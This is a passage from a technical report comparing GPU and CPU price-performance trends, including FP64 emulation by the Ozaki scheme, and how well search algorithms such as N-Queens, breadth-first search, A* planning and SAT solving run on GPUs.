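The FP32 row is misleading for most searches because, from 2020, it uses the speed of the tensor cores, which work on a shortened format called TF32. A Rubin GPU does 2,000 trillion TF32 operations per second on its tensor cores but only 130 trillion FP32 operations per second on its ordinary units. A search that compares, adds and branches has to use the ordinary units. The closest evidence for those units is a study by the economist Martin Baily and colleagues, which Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise for leaving out tensor cores. Baily and colleagues found that the price of a given amount of FP32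 arithmetic fell by about 24% a year, so a dollar bought about 32% more each year, but their data mix data-centre GPUs with desktop and mobile ones.

These rates are well below those that NVIDIA advertises. In 2024 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a thousandfold gain in AI computing over eight years, or 138% a year. That figure compares 19 trillion 16-bit (FP16) operations per second on a 2016 chip with 20,000 trillion 4-bit (FP4) operations per second on a 2024 chip. The 2024 number also assumes that half the entries in one of the matrices being multiplied are zeros, which the chip can skip. Without the shorter numbers and the skipped zeros, the gain is still very fast, at about 130-fold. Further gains from shortening numbers can't continue for long, because they are already down to four bits.

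### Ten years at these rates

Dividing the growth in speed by the growth in price gives the growth per dollar. For the best GPU of each year, the results are

FP16 arithmetic per dollar: 1.687 / 1.227 ≈ 1.37, or about 37% a year

memory bandwidth per dollar: 1.296 / 1.227 ≈ 1.056, or 5.6% a year

Over ten years, those rates compound to about 24 times as much FP16 arithmetic per dollar and 1.7 times as much bandwidth. A program that can keep the tensor cores busy therefore does about 24 times as much work per dollar, but one that spends its time waiting for memory does only 1.7 times as much, because by the roofline rule its speed follows bandwidth.

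The choice of GPU sample matters less than the gap between FP16 compute and memory bandwidth. Across all GPUs, Del Sozzo and colleagues report that FP16 performance per dollar grew by 40.8% a year and bandwidth per dollar by 7.8%, which gives increases of 31 times and 2.1 times over ten years. Both calculations use nominal prices and peak speeds. With inflation of 2.5% a year, each ten-year figure would be 28% higher in constant dollars.

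The prices are also uncertain. NVIDIA doesn't usually publish prices for its best data-centre GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. The study has prices for only 68 of the 102 models, ranging from $1,300 to $55,000. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the past rates will continue, because much of the progress came from steps that can't be repeated indefinitely, such as using numbers with fewer bits and packaging two chips as one.

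Performance per watt has improved faster than performance per dollar. For the best GPU of each year, FP16 speed per watt grew 55.4% a year and bandwidth per watt grew 19.4%. Over ten years, that compounds to a factor of about 82 for FP16 and 5.9 for bandwidth. An organisation limited mainly by its building's power supply would therefore gain much more on a bandwidth-limited search than one limited mainly by its budget.

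### Why FP64 hardware has declined

NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, could do 34 trillion FP64 operations per second on its ordinary units and 67 trillion on its tensor cores. The B200 of 2024 does about 40 trillion, and the B300 of 2025 only about 1.3 trillion. Rubin is back up to 33 trillion, one trillion below the H100's ordinary units (TechBriefly, 2026).

This is because space on the chip is limited, and neural networks don't need the large FP64 circuits. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that NVIDIA rebalanced the B300's tensor cores towards FP4 but otherwise kept the B200's architecture.

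Some searches gain almost nothing from batching on a B300. Multiplying a sparse matrix by a single vector already runs the FP64 units close to their peak, so multiplying by several vectors at once would add almost no speed.

Matsuoka gives a similar example from physics. A simulation that updates each point of a grid from its six neighbours does about 0.5 operations per byte. The B300's memory could supply data for 4 trillion of these operations per second, but its FP64 units can do only 1.3 trillion.

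### Emulating FP64 on low-precision units

A GPU can still get FP64 accuracy from low-precision units by breaking each long number into short ones. The usual method is the Ozaki scheme, which has two main versions.

Ozaki I works like long multiplication. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 using only two-digit numbers, split them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. Then

1,234 × 5,678 = (12 × 56) × 10,000 + (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) × 100 + 34 × 78 = 7,006,652

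The GPU does the same thing with whole matrices. It puts the numbers on a common scale, splits each into short pieces, and multiplies the matrices of pieces on the tensor cores. Then it shifts the results into place and adds them. The number of multiplications rises quickly with precision. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, so it needs eight pieces of seven bits. Multiplying every piece of one number by every piece of another takes 64 small products.

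Ozaki II uses remainders instead. Suppose a machine can handle only small numbers and needs to multiply 12 by 11. It can work with the remainders after division by 7, 9 and 11:

| Divisor | Remainder of 12 | Remainder of 11 | Remainder of their product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

132 is the only whole number from 0 to 692 that leaves remainders of 6, 6 and 0 when divided by 7, 9 and 11. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees a single answer whenever no two divisors share a factor greater than 1, and it also provides a way to find that answer. More precision requires more divisors, but the number of small products grows only in proportion to the number of divisors.

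In Matsuoka's model, a version for FP8 tensor cores needs 3r + 1 FP8 products for each FP64 product, where r is the number of divisors. His speed estimates imply 12 divisors, or 37 FP8 products. At that rate, Rubin's 17,500 trillion FP8 operations per second would allow about 473 trillion emulated FP64 operations per second (17,500/37), but NVIDIA lists about 200 trillion. Matsuoka suspects that the time spent converting the inputs explains the difference, and proposes testing this with matrices of different sizes.

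Some scientific programs already benefit from emulation. NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* describes a version of Ozaki I in the company's standard matrix library. The software checks the inputs, chooses enough bits to match the accuracy of FP64 hardware, and uses that hardware instead when emulation wouldn't help. Quantum Espresso, a program for calculating the properties of materials, ran 1.5 times faster overall. With only 39 bits it ran almost three times faster, and its output still agreed to 12 significant digits. These tests used an RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with little FP64 hardware, so the baseline was slow.

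That library uses INT8, or 8-bit whole numbers, but Tom's Hardware lists only 250 trillion INT8 operations per second for Rubin, a seventieth of its FP8 rate. Researchers have therefore been adapting the scheme to other formats. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) showed that the scheme can run on FP8 tensor cores, and *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extended it to FP4. (DGEMM is the standard name for FP64 multiplication of dense matrices, which are mostly non-zero.) *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) focuses on reducing the computation needed to convert the inputs.

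The main obstacle to using emulation in search is the overhead of converting the numbers. When a GPU multiplies two dense matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, it uses each number 10,000 times, so converting it adds little to the total work. In a sparse matrix-vector product, it uses each matrix entry only once. Matsuoka finds that, with current conversion overhead, these products should run on the ordinary FP64 units. The linear relaxations in branch and bound usually have sparse matrices, so emulation helps them little.

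Some methods for solving a linear relaxation multiply by the same matrix thousands of times. Converting the matrix once and storing the result would avoid repeating the conversion, but the converted entries take up 3.8 times as much memory, and the GPU has to read them again for every product. Matsuoka calculates that this would limit the speed to about 35% of what memory bandwidth allows for the original numbers. He proposes a circuit that would convert numbers as they arrive from memory, but no chip has one yet.

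### AMD's alternative

AMD is still building GPUs with fast FP64 hardware. Its best GPU of 2025 had 63 times the FP64 speed of NVIDIA's, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. AMD has split its next generation into the MI455X for large AI systems and the MI430X for both scientific computing and AI. It projects 288 trillion FP64 operations per second for the MI430X, 8.7 times Rubin's figure, and expects to release it in 2027.

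AMD argues that FP64 emulation doesn't give scientific computing the combination of accuracy and speed it needs. AMD and NVIDIA are each promoting their own products, and whether emulation is good enough depends on the calculation. NVIDIA's results are good evidence that it works for large dense matrices. AMD's hardware has the advantage for programs that do a lot of other FP64 arithmetic.

Neither approach makes much difference to the sparse matrix-vector product, however. The MI430X's memory bandwidth of 23.3 TB/s supports 3.9 trillion of these operations per second, compared with 3.2 trillion for Rubin, so its 8.7-fold advantage in FP64 speed shrinks to 1.2-fold.

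### CPUs, caches and the speed of a single core

The table compares AMD's top server CPU of 2017 with its top Venice model of 2026 to give a rough idea of how much more CPU computing a dollar buys.

| | EPYC 7601 (2017) | Venice (2026) | Annual growth per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $4,200 | $14,904 | |
| Cores | 32 | 256 | 9% |
| Cache | 64 MB | 1,024 MB | 18% |
| Memory bandwidth | 170 GB/s | 1,600 GB/s | 11% |

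These CPU rates come from the list prices of two chips from one company, so they are much less certain than the GPU rates. The CPU prices also exclude memory modules, while a GPU's price includes its memory. Even so, bandwidth per dollar seems to have grown at least as fast on CPUs as on GPUs, and cache per dollar has grown faster than either.

John Hennessy and David Patterson calculated in 2017 that the speed of a single processor core grew by 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, but by about 3.5% a year after 2015. Over ten years, a program that runs on one core would become 66 times faster at the earlier rate and 1.4 times faster at the later one. The slowdown began when chips reached the limit of how much heat they could shed, which stopped engineers from raising clock speeds as they had before.

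Progress has picked up somewhat since then. AMD reported that its 2024 cores complete 16% more instructions per clock tick than its 2022 cores, or about 8% a year. Wccftech reports that NVIDIA's Vera CPU has twice the performance of its predecessor, Grace, on tasks such as data processing and compression. Vera has 88 cores and Grace has 72, so performance per core would have risen about 1.6-fold in roughly three years. NVIDIA chose those tasks, and some of the gain may come from faster memory.

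Memory latency, the time needed to fetch a single item, has barely changed. In a 2017 doctoral thesis, Kevin Chang of Carnegie Mellon University compared memory chips from 1999 and 2017. Capacity had grown 128-fold and bandwidth 20-fold, but latency had improved only 1.3-fold, or about 1.5% a year. SAT solvers have probably gained more from larger caches than from improvements in the memory itself.

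### Memory shortages and rental prices in 2026

The long-run trends don't guarantee that computing gets cheaper every year. In 2026, demand from AI data centres made memory scarce, including the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that sits next to GPUs. NVIDIA lowered its bandwidth target for Rubin because suppliers struggled to reach the planned 22 TB/s, according to Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints*. Rising memory costs also led NVIDIA to reduce the memory in its Rubin systems, according to an industry analysis described in Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Cuts Vera Rubin Memory Capacity as HBM4 Costs Rise*.

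Many users rent GPUs by the hour, and rents both rose and fell during the autumn. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices for four NVIDIA models by 17% to 21% from 1 October (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus.

A 21% price rise cancels about half a year of progress at Epoch's rate of 49% a year. It cancels three and a half years for a search limited by memory bandwidth, because a dollar buys only 5.6% more bandwidth each year. For such a search, market conditions in the month someone rents a GPU may therefore matter more than the year.

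Even the current rental price depends on how it is measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that price for actual rentals in mid-October, when the median advertised rate was $3.53. At $2.74 an hour, 13 months of continuous rental would cost $26,000, which Epoch gives as the H100's 2025 purchase price. A buyer also has to pay for the rest of the server and the electricity, so renting is likely to be cheaper for a search that runs only occasionally.

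### Which searches each trend helps

The next table extends each trend over ten years and lists the searches that depend most on it. The GPU rows use the best GPU of each year, and the rows for CPU cores and cache use the two AMD chips. The last two rows show improvements in speed, not adjusted for price.

| Resource | Annual growth | Over ten years | Searches that depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
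| FP16 matrix arithmetic per dollar | 37% | 24× | Game-tree search guided by a large neural network |
| GPU memory bandwidth per dollar | 5.6% | 1.7× | Linear relaxations solved with sparse products; scans of large tables |
| CPU cache per dollar | 18% | 5× | SAT solving and path-finding whose data nearly fit in cache |
| CPU cores per dollar | 9% | 2.5× | Branch and bound with many independent subproblems |
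| Speed of one CPU core | 3.5% to 8% | 1.4× to 2.2× | Any search with one long chain of decisions |
| Memory latency | 1.5% | 1.2× | SAT solving on formulas far larger than the cache |

No single row of the table covers brute-force enumeration. Testing a key takes whole-number arithmetic and almost no memory traffic, so enumeration benefits from improvements in a GPU's ordinary units. The best guide is probably the 32% a year implied by Baily and colleagues' FP32 prices, which would give 16 times as much computing per dollar after ten years. Custom search chips follow a separate trend.

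The equal-cost speedup from moving a search to a GPU rises only if GPU performance per dollar grows faster than CPU performance per dollar. On work that divides easily, CPUs improve by roughly 13% to 18% a year through both more cores and faster cores. For a search that can use tensor cores fully, GPU growth of 37% a year would double the equal-cost speedup about every four years. For a search limited by memory bandwidth, GPU growth of 5.6% a year is below the CPU's roughly 11%, so the equal-cost speedup may not rise.

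## Which searches suit GPUs with little redesign?

GPUs suit a search that splits into thousands of small jobs, provided that each job needs little memory, runs much the same instructions as the others and never has to exchange data with them. Counting the solutions of a chess puzzle and playing out random games both come close to this. Breadth-first search and A* path-finding are harder because all their threads work on one shared record of the states already visited.

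### Counting queens

The N-Queens problem is to count the ways to place N queens on an N×N chessboard so that none attacks another. Nobody has a general formula, so a program has to search for every solution. It places one queen per row and backtracks when a row has no safe square.

To divide the work, the program first fills the top few rows in every legal way. Each partly filled board is the root of its own subtree. The subtrees don't overlap, so the total is the sum of their counts. Solutions come in mirror-image pairs, so the program needs to try only half the squares in the top row.

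Inside a subtree, each thread uses a method that the programmer Jeff Somers published in the early 2000s. The method records the attacked squares in a row as three binary numbers, one for columns and one for each direction of diagonal, so the thread doesn't have to scan the board. For example, if the first queen on a 4×4 board is in the second column, her position is 0100. In the next row, the column number is still 0100, but one diagonal number shifts left to 1000 and the other shifts right to 0010. Combining the three with "or" gives 1110, so the only safe square is in the last column.

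In the Swansea University doctoral thesis *Solving Hard Problems at Scale using Massively Parallel Manycore Processors*, Pantekis (2025) counts solutions to the n-queens problem by giving each GPU thread one partly filled board to search alone. If a queen leaves only one safe square in the next row, the thread fills that square at once, much like unit propagation in a SAT solver. Eight A100s, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs of 2020, counted the solutions for 25 queens in 7.8 days of running time.

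An earlier design in the same thesis split the search into four GPU programs that ran in turn and passed the boards through main memory. Even with 15 queens, it was slower than a sequential CPU program, because each step did so little arithmetic that the GPU spent most of its time moving boards.

Pantekis's solver outperformed earlier GPU solvers, but the one in Yao and Li's *High-Performance N-Queens Solver on GPU* (2025) is more than ten times as fast on the same eight A100s. Using eight RTX 5090 gaming cards, Yao and Li counted the solutions for 27 queens in 28.4 days. Their count, 234,907,967,154,122,528, confirmed a result that had taken about a year on FPGAs, chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture.

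Each thread stores four 4-byte numbers for each row it may have to return to. For 24 rows, this takes 384 bytes, which fits in the small, fast memory inside each of the GPU's multiprocessors. Smaller boards need fewer rows. Cutting the storage to 256 bytes per thread made room for more threads and reduced the time for 22 queens by 30%.

The speed of main memory hardly matters for counting n-queens solutions. An A100 was about 45% slower than an RTX 4090, another gaming card, despite having almost twice the memory bandwidth, but it has less than half as many cores. The gaming card is therefore the better choice for this task, and it is also much cheaper.

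The main waste comes from subtrees of different sizes. For 27 queens, Yao and Li divided 454 million subproblems among the eight GPUs, using earlier timings to set each GPU's share. The first GPU to finish still took 23 days, and the last took 28.4. With a perfect split, all eight would have finished in about 25 days.

Neither project compares its final solver with a current CPU. Both cite CPU records from 2004 and 2007. In the 2004 record, 68 Pentium 4 Xeon processors took 22 days to solve 24 queens. Eight RTX 5090s need about 38 minutes, but most of that 800-fold gap could be two decades of progress in chips. The equal-cost speedup is therefore unknown, but it's probably well above one, because a search with similar demands passes the test easily.

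### Random games in a hypercube

That search looks for long paths in a puzzle called Snake-in-the-Box. The snake moves along the edges of a cube and may never enter a corner next to one it has already visited, apart from the corner it has just left. On an ordinary cube, the longest possible path has four edges, such as the path through corners 000, 001, 011, 111 and 110. The interesting cases have more dimensions. An eight-dimensional cube has 256 corners, and its longest known path has 98 edges.

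Nested Monte Carlo search tackles the puzzle with playouts, which make random legal moves until the snake is stuck. A playout's score is the length of the path. At level 1, the program tries each possible next move and completes each path with a playout. It then makes the next move of the best complete path found so far and repeats the process from there. Level 2 does the same but completes each path with a level 1 search instead of a playout.

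Buzer and Cazenave, in *GPU for Monte Carlo Search*, gave each warp its own nested search. One thread handles the upper levels. Whenever the search needs a playout, each of the warp's 32 threads plays one, and the warp keeps the best. The warp has to wait for its longest playout, so if playout lengths vary by about 15% around their average, it takes 31% longer than the average playout.

Memory limits the size of the puzzle. A game needs about 80 bytes in eight dimensions, 610 in eleven and a kilobyte in twelve, where 128 games no longer fit in a multiprocessor's fast memory. Random reads from that memory took about 19 nanoseconds in the tests. When the data overflowed the cache into main memory, reads took hundreds of nanoseconds or more.

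The paper's headline figure, a speedup of 420 over "a single CPU", is a prediction, and the comparison is with a single core. Buzer and Cazenave found that random memory access was about 16 times slower for a GPU core than for a CPU core. Their GPU, an RTX 3080, has 8,704 cores, so they estimated

8,704 / (16 × 1.3) ≈ 420

The measured speedups were close to this, at 380 to 390 for level 1 and 471 to 521 for level 2. Little redesign was necessary. A first version that reused the existing C++ code already ran at half the speed of the final one.

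The CPU was a Ryzen 9 3900X, which has 12 cores and cost $499 at launch, while the GPU cost $699. If the search spreads perfectly over the 12 cores, the lowest and highest measurements give

equal-cost speedup = (380 / 12) / (699 / 499) ≈ 23

equal-cost speedup = (521 / 12) / (699 / 499) ≈ 31

Each CPU core can also run two threads, which raised its output by about half in the paper's arithmetic test. If the playouts gained as much, the equal-cost speedup would still be 15 to 20 times. The GPU is clearly faster, though these figures measure how fast the search runs, not how much sooner it finds a longer snake.

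### Breadth-first search on large graphs

A graph is a network of points joined by links, such as a road map or a social network. Breadth-first search starts at one point and finds every point one link away, then every point two links away, and so on. The points it has just reached are called the frontier. A GPU can process all the points in a frontier in parallel, but it has to finish each frontier before starting the next.

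The number of levels depends on the graph. *BLEST* (Elbek and Kaya, 2025) describes a search that reached 35 million of the 61 million accounts in a Twitter graph in 15 levels, an average of 2.3 million per level. A map of Europe's roads has 50 million points, but a search across it can need about 30,000 levels, which average fewer than 2,000 points each, too few to keep a large GPU busy.

Threads also have to communicate, because two of them may reach the same point at the same moment. They need a shared record of visited points and a safe way to update it. Their workloads are uneven, since some points have millions of links and others only one. *Performance Analysis of HPC applications on the Aurora Supercomputer* (2025) notes that memory accesses are scattered, with little arithmetic between them.

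Elbek and Kaya's program BLEST handles uneven jobs by cutting the graph into packets of at most 128 entries and giving each warp one packet at a time. It queues only the packets that touch the frontier. It runs all levels in a single GPU launch to avoid thousands of launch delays.

BLEST can use tensor cores, which is unusual for a classical search, because they have a mode for 1-bit numbers. The program divides the points into groups of eight. Suppose the first two points of a group are in the frontier, which the program writes as 11000000. Another point has incoming links from the second, fourth and seventh members of the group, written as 01010010. Combining the two with a bitwise "and" gives 01000000. One bit is still set, so the search has reached the point with those incoming links. A tensor core does 64 of these checks in one instruction.

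Faster arithmetic made only a modest difference, however. In the later version of the program, described in *Graph Traversal on Tensor Cores* (Elbek and Kaya, 2026), a layout that needs an eighth as many tensor-core instructions ran only 1.2 times faster on average. On the Twitter graph, switching to ordinary GPU cores for the busiest levels helped more, cutting the search from 18.8 to 6.6 milliseconds. In those levels, the ordinary cores check each unvisited point for a neighbour in the frontier.

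The tensor-core method also has a narrow use because it detects whether a point has a neighbour in the frontier, but doesn't identify which one. That is enough to count links, but a route planner that adds up road lengths must also identify the neighbour that the route came from.

Across 14 large graphs, the 2026 version on an H200 GPU was on average 22 times faster than GAP, a standard parallel CPU program, and 5.9 to 8.1 times faster than earlier GPU programs. The speedup over GAP ranged from 5 to 40, and on the European road map it was 11. These figures exclude the time to renumber the points and build the packets. This preparation takes seconds, while a search takes milliseconds, so the method saves time overall only when many searches run on the same graph.

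The CPU baseline probably comes from old hardware. The 2026 paper describes a 64-core machine, but its CPU times match those of the 2025 paper, which used two 22-core Xeons of a 2017 design. AMD's Venice has about six times the cores and memory bandwidth of those two Xeons combined. If GAP ran proportionally faster on Venice, the H200's average lead would fall below fourfold, and the GPU would be the better buy only if it cost less than four times as much as the CPU.

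The case for GPUs is stronger when a program must run many searches on the same graph. For example, measuring how central each person is in a social network takes a breadth-first search from every person. Elbek and Kaya did this for a network of 65.6 million people in about an hour on 100 GPUs. Running searches in batches made each one 2.7 times faster on average than running it alone, and 26 times faster than an established CPU program on 64 cores. If the GPU hardware costs five times as much as the CPU hardware, the 26-fold speedup is about fivefold for the same money.

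### A* and its shared queue

A* finds the lowest-cost route to a goal. For each state it reaches, it adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost, which comes from a rule called a heuristic. It keeps the waiting states in a priority queue, which always returns the one with the lowest total. A* expands that state by generating the states one move away, discards any it has already reached at the same or lower cost, and adds the rest to the queue.

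The queue and the duplicate check are both problems on a GPU. If thousands of threads all take the best state from one queue, they spend their time waiting for each other. They also have to look up every new state in a table that may contain hundreds of millions of entries.

GA*, which Zhou and Zeng introduced in 2015, keeps thousands of separate queues on the GPU and takes the best state from each at the same time. In *A Parallel CPU-GPU Framework for Cost-Bounded DFS*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) report that it runs up to 45 times as fast as traditional A* on a CPU in large search spaces. Other programs keep one queue but take states from it in large batches.

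Both methods expand some states that ordinary A* would have skipped. Suppose the cheapest route costs 50. With a consistent heuristic, A* must expand every reachable state whose estimated total cost is below 50, so expanding these states early wastes nothing. But if only ten such states are waiting and the GPU expands a thousand, the other 990 expansions may be useless. In the worst case, each step reveals just one useful state. A search that needed 1,000 expansions would then still take 1,000 steps but do up to a million expansions. Large searches with many equally promising states waste much less work.

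The program may also reach a state by a worse route first and have to expand it again when it finds a better one. After finding a route to the goal, it has to continue until no waiting state could lead to a better one.

Delaying duplicate checks makes them easier to batch and need not add to this overhead. *Evaluation of Baseline Methods for IDD-based SSD External Memory Search* (2026) compared CPU versions of A*, some of which check each state when they generate it and others when they take it from the queue. All the versions expanded the same number of states on every problem.

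### A GPU planner from 2010, revived

The most recent test of GPU A* is on planning problems, where the task is to find the series of actions with the lowest total weight that leads from a starting situation to a goal. *After 15 Years of a Sleeping Beauty* (Dougherty and Edelkamp, 2026) updates a planner called CuDPlan. The GPU expands states in batches and calculates the heuristic, while eight CPU threads remove duplicates.

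The baseline for measuring the GPU's contribution was the same code with the GPU's part run serially on the CPU. On searches of a few thousand states, the GPU version was about 10% slower because of its start-up time, but it was 1.5 times faster at 418,000 states and 4.4 times faster at a million. The baseline did the GPU's share of the work on one core, so the speedup over a whole CPU would be smaller. Both versions use the same search loop, so the comparison doesn't measure any search overhead from batching.

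The CPU is now the bottleneck. On problems that took at least a second, removing duplicates typically took 46% of the running time, while checking which actions were possible and applying them took less than 8% on the GPU. By Amdahl's law, making duplicate removal instant would speed up the planner by about 85%, compared with about 8% for making the two GPU steps instant.

CuDPlan also runs out of memory far more often than time. In tests with a five-minute limit, it failed 124 times for lack of memory and nine times for lack of time. The planner generates about 1.75 million states per second, which would fill its table of 134 million entries in 77 seconds. A larger table let it solve 52 of the 125 problems on which it had run out of memory. Moving the table to the GPU would remove the CPU bottleneck but could make the memory shortage worse. *A Survey of Parallel A* (2017) notes that a GPU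 has several orders of magnitude less memory per core than a CPU, which limits how large a search it can finish.

A better heuristic can matter more than the speed gained from a GPU. CuDPlan's main heuristic adds up weights from a small table, which suits a GPU well. LM-cut, a heuristic that runs on the CPU, takes much longer per state but gives better estimates. On one parking problem, CuDPlan generated 227 million states in 66 seconds, while a CPU planner with LM-cut expanded 643 states in 1.2 seconds. CuDPlan handled states about 6,400 times as fast, but it went through about 350,000 times as many, so it took 55 times as long.

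Of 1,827 problems, the LM-cut planner solved 820 within five minutes and CuDPlan solved 668, but they failed on different problems. CuDPlan solved all 17 problems based on Tetris, while LM-cut solved three. The estimated gain from combining the planners is useful, but small for adding a GPU. Dougherty and Edelkamp estimate that running CuDPlan for five minutes and then LM-cut for 25 would solve 1,003 problems, compared with 968 for 30 minutes of LM-cut alone.

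Depth-first versions of A* avoid the memory problem. A GPU version called block-parallel IDA* kept its threads busy, according to the *Survey of Parallel A**, but still searched less efficiently than the best CPU programs. Those programs use pattern databases, which are tables of exact distances for a simplified version of the puzzle and take a lot of memory.

Futuhi and Sturtevant instead run the depth-first search on CPU threads and use the GPU to calculate the heuristic in batches, with a neural network trained on such tables. On Rubik's Cube, this method performed about as well as a parallel search that used only the CPU.

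The table compares the four searches, with planning as the example of A*.

| Search | Memory | Communication | Divergence | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-Queens | 256 to 384 bytes per thread | None until the final sum | Subtrees differ in size; about 12% of GPU time idle in the 27-queens run | No current CPU baseline; over 10× an earlier GPU solver |
| Snake-in-the-Box | 80 to 610 bytes per playout | Each warp picks the best of 32 playouts | Warps take about 31% longer than the average playout | 380× to 521× one CPU core; roughly 15× to 31× at equal cost |
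| Breadth-first search | About 1 to 23 GB, shared by all threads | After every level, plus updates to the record of visited points | Severe without equal-sized packets | 5× to 40× a parallel CPU program, probably on 2017 chips |
| A* planning | A shared table of 134 million states or more | After every batch, between GPU and CPU | Low when calculating the simple heuristic | 0.9× to 4.4× the same code with the GPU's part run serially |

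## Can GPUs speed up logical search such as SAT solving?

A GPU can run unit propagation hundreds of times as fast as a CPU core, but only if it has thousands of different assignments to work on at once. That suits some jobs well, such as generating random solutions. But a solver deciding whether one hard formula has a solution normally follows a single assignment, and each step depends on the last. Researchers have tried replacing part of this search with matrix arithmetic, or moving parts of the solver to the GPU. So far, CPU-only solvers running on many cores do about as well as the best of these systems.

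### Learning from a contradiction

Nearly all leading SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, which João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah introduced in 1996. The solver repeats four steps:

1. Decide: guess a value for a variable that doesn't have one yet.
2. Propagate: apply unit propagation until it forces nothing more or makes every literal of some clause false.
3. Learn: after a contradiction, work out which assignments caused it, and add a clause that rules out that combination.
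4. Backjump: undo guesses until the new clause forces a value, then continue from there.

The solver has found a solution when every variable has a value and no clause has failed. If a contradiction appears when there are no guesses left to undo, the formula has no solution.

Suppose a large formula includes these three clauses:

- not c or d
- not a or not d or e
- not a or not d or not e

The solver guesses that a is true, then b, then c. The first clause forces d to be true, and the second forces e to be true, which makes every literal in the third clause false. The solver traces this contradiction back to a, d and e all being true. Since a and d together forced e, they can't both be true, so the solver adds the clause "not a or not d".

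The guess about b did not contribute to the contradiction, so the solver undoes both c and b and returns to the point where only a had a value. The new clause then forces d to be false, and "not c or d" in turn forces c to be false. A solver that only backtracked might have tried the other value of b later and run into the same contradiction. The learned clause prevents this whatever values the other variables have.

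Learning also makes the search hard to divide. Each new clause changes what the solver deduces and which variable it guesses next, so a second processor can't start on step 1,000 while the first is on step 10.

### Two watched literals

After each assignment, the solver has to find the clauses that now have only one literal left. Checking every clause would be far too slow, so most solvers use a method that Matthew Moskewicz and colleagues introduced in 2001 with a solver called Chaff. The solver watches two literals in each clause, neither of them false, and ignores the clause until one of them becomes false.

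Take the clause "x2 or not x5 or x7", with watches on x2 and "not x5":

- If x7 becomes false, the solver does nothing, because x7 has no watch.
- If instead x5 becomes true, "not x5" is false. The solver looks through the clause for another literal that isn't false, finds x7, and moves the watch there.
- If x2 then becomes false, the solver looks for another replacement and finds none. Only x7 is left, so it must be true.

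When the solver backtracks, it can leave the watches where they are. Watching literals saves little work on a clause of three literals, but learned clauses are often much longer, and the solver doesn't need to check them after most assignments.

A CPU handles watched-literal propagation well. The solver jumps to a clause and reads a few literals to determine its next step, while the caches keep recently used clauses close to the processor. On a GPU, 32 threads with one clause each would read from 32 scattered places in memory and take different amounts of time to search their clauses. Two threads might also need to add entries to the same watch list at once.

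Researchers have tried for more than a decade to run propagation on a GPU. *SAT Sampling at Scale via GPU-based Boolean Constraint Propagation* (Nadel, Shalmon and Strichman, October 2026) reviews these attempts. None of the SAT work it covers reported GPU propagation that beat watched literals on a CPU. One group parallelised the search on random formulas and conceded that sequential solvers were faster by orders of magnitude.

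Unit propagation is P-complete, so there is probably no method that makes every individual propagation highly parallel. A GPU can instead run many propagations at the same time.

### Thousands of assignments at once

Nadel and colleagues took this approach with GPAP, the propagation engine inside their sampler GPAP-S. It replaces watched literals with an older method that does more work but gives every thread nearly the same instructions. Each clause has a counter for how many of its literals aren't yet false and a key that identifies the last one remaining.

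GPAP calculates the key by numbering the literals (x1 is 0, "not x1" is 1, x2 is 2, and so on) and adding the numbers of the remaining literals. In the clause "x2 or not x5 or x7", the literals are numbers 2, 9 and 12.

| Step | Literals left | Counter | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x2, not x5, x7 | 3 | 23 |
| x5 becomes true | x2, x7 | 2 | 14 |
| x2 becomes false | x7 | 1 | 12 |

A counter of 1 means that the last remaining literal must be true, and the key, 12, identifies it as x7. A counter of 0 would mean a contradiction. The thread doesn't have to read the clause in either case.

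Earlier solvers combined the numbers with the bitwise operation XOR, which gives keys of 7, 14 and 12 for the same steps. GPAP uses a sum so that it can update both values with one subtraction, and packs them into a single 32-bit word. If each value gets 16 bits, the word starts as 23 × 65,536 + 3, and making "not x5" false subtracts 9 × 65,536 + 1. The GPU can do this in one indivisible instruction that also returns the old word. If two threads make two literals of the same clause false at once, the hardware applies the updates one after the other, so exactly one thread finds that the clause has one literal left, and neither has to lock the clause.

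After each assignment, this method has to update every clause that contains the newly false literal, whereas a solver using watched literals skips most of them. A solver that backtracks would also have to reverse those updates, which GPAP-S avoids by never backtracking.

Each attempt, or job, needs its own counters and keys, so memory limits how many can run:

number of jobs ≤ free GPU memory / (4M + N/4 + 4N)

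Here M is the number of clauses with at least three literals, N is the number of variables, and the last line is in bytes. The first term is the four-byte word for each clause, the second is one bit per literal for the current assignment, and the third is a list of assigned variables waiting for propagation. The largest circuits in the tests had about 1.1 million clauses, and a 24-gigabyte card still had room for 5,161 jobs. An industrial formula with 10 million long clauses and 2 million variables would need 48.5 megabytes per job, so the same card would have room for about 500 jobs, too few for a GPU that can keep a few thousand warps active.

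The speedups of 83 to 1,571 times over CMSGen on one CPU core are for sampling, where users want many solutions to a formula that has plenty of them. Without clause learning, a failed attempt doesn't make the next one more likely to succeed, and no number of failures proves that a formula has no solution.

For sampling, though, propagation performed much better than the gradient methods that other GPU samplers use. Nadel and colleagues compared GPAP-S with two of these samplers, DEMOTIC and Recurrent. When random inputs often produced the required circuit output, GPAP-S was 2.2 times as fast as DEMOTIC and 8 to 19 times as fast as Recurrent. They then required the output that had appeared least often in 262,144 random simulations of each circuit. DEMOTIC found no solution on five of seven circuits, and GPAP-S was 85 to 147 times as fast as Recurrent. Gradient samplers round a fractional answer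 to true and false values, and the rounded answer is usually wrong when solutions are scarce.

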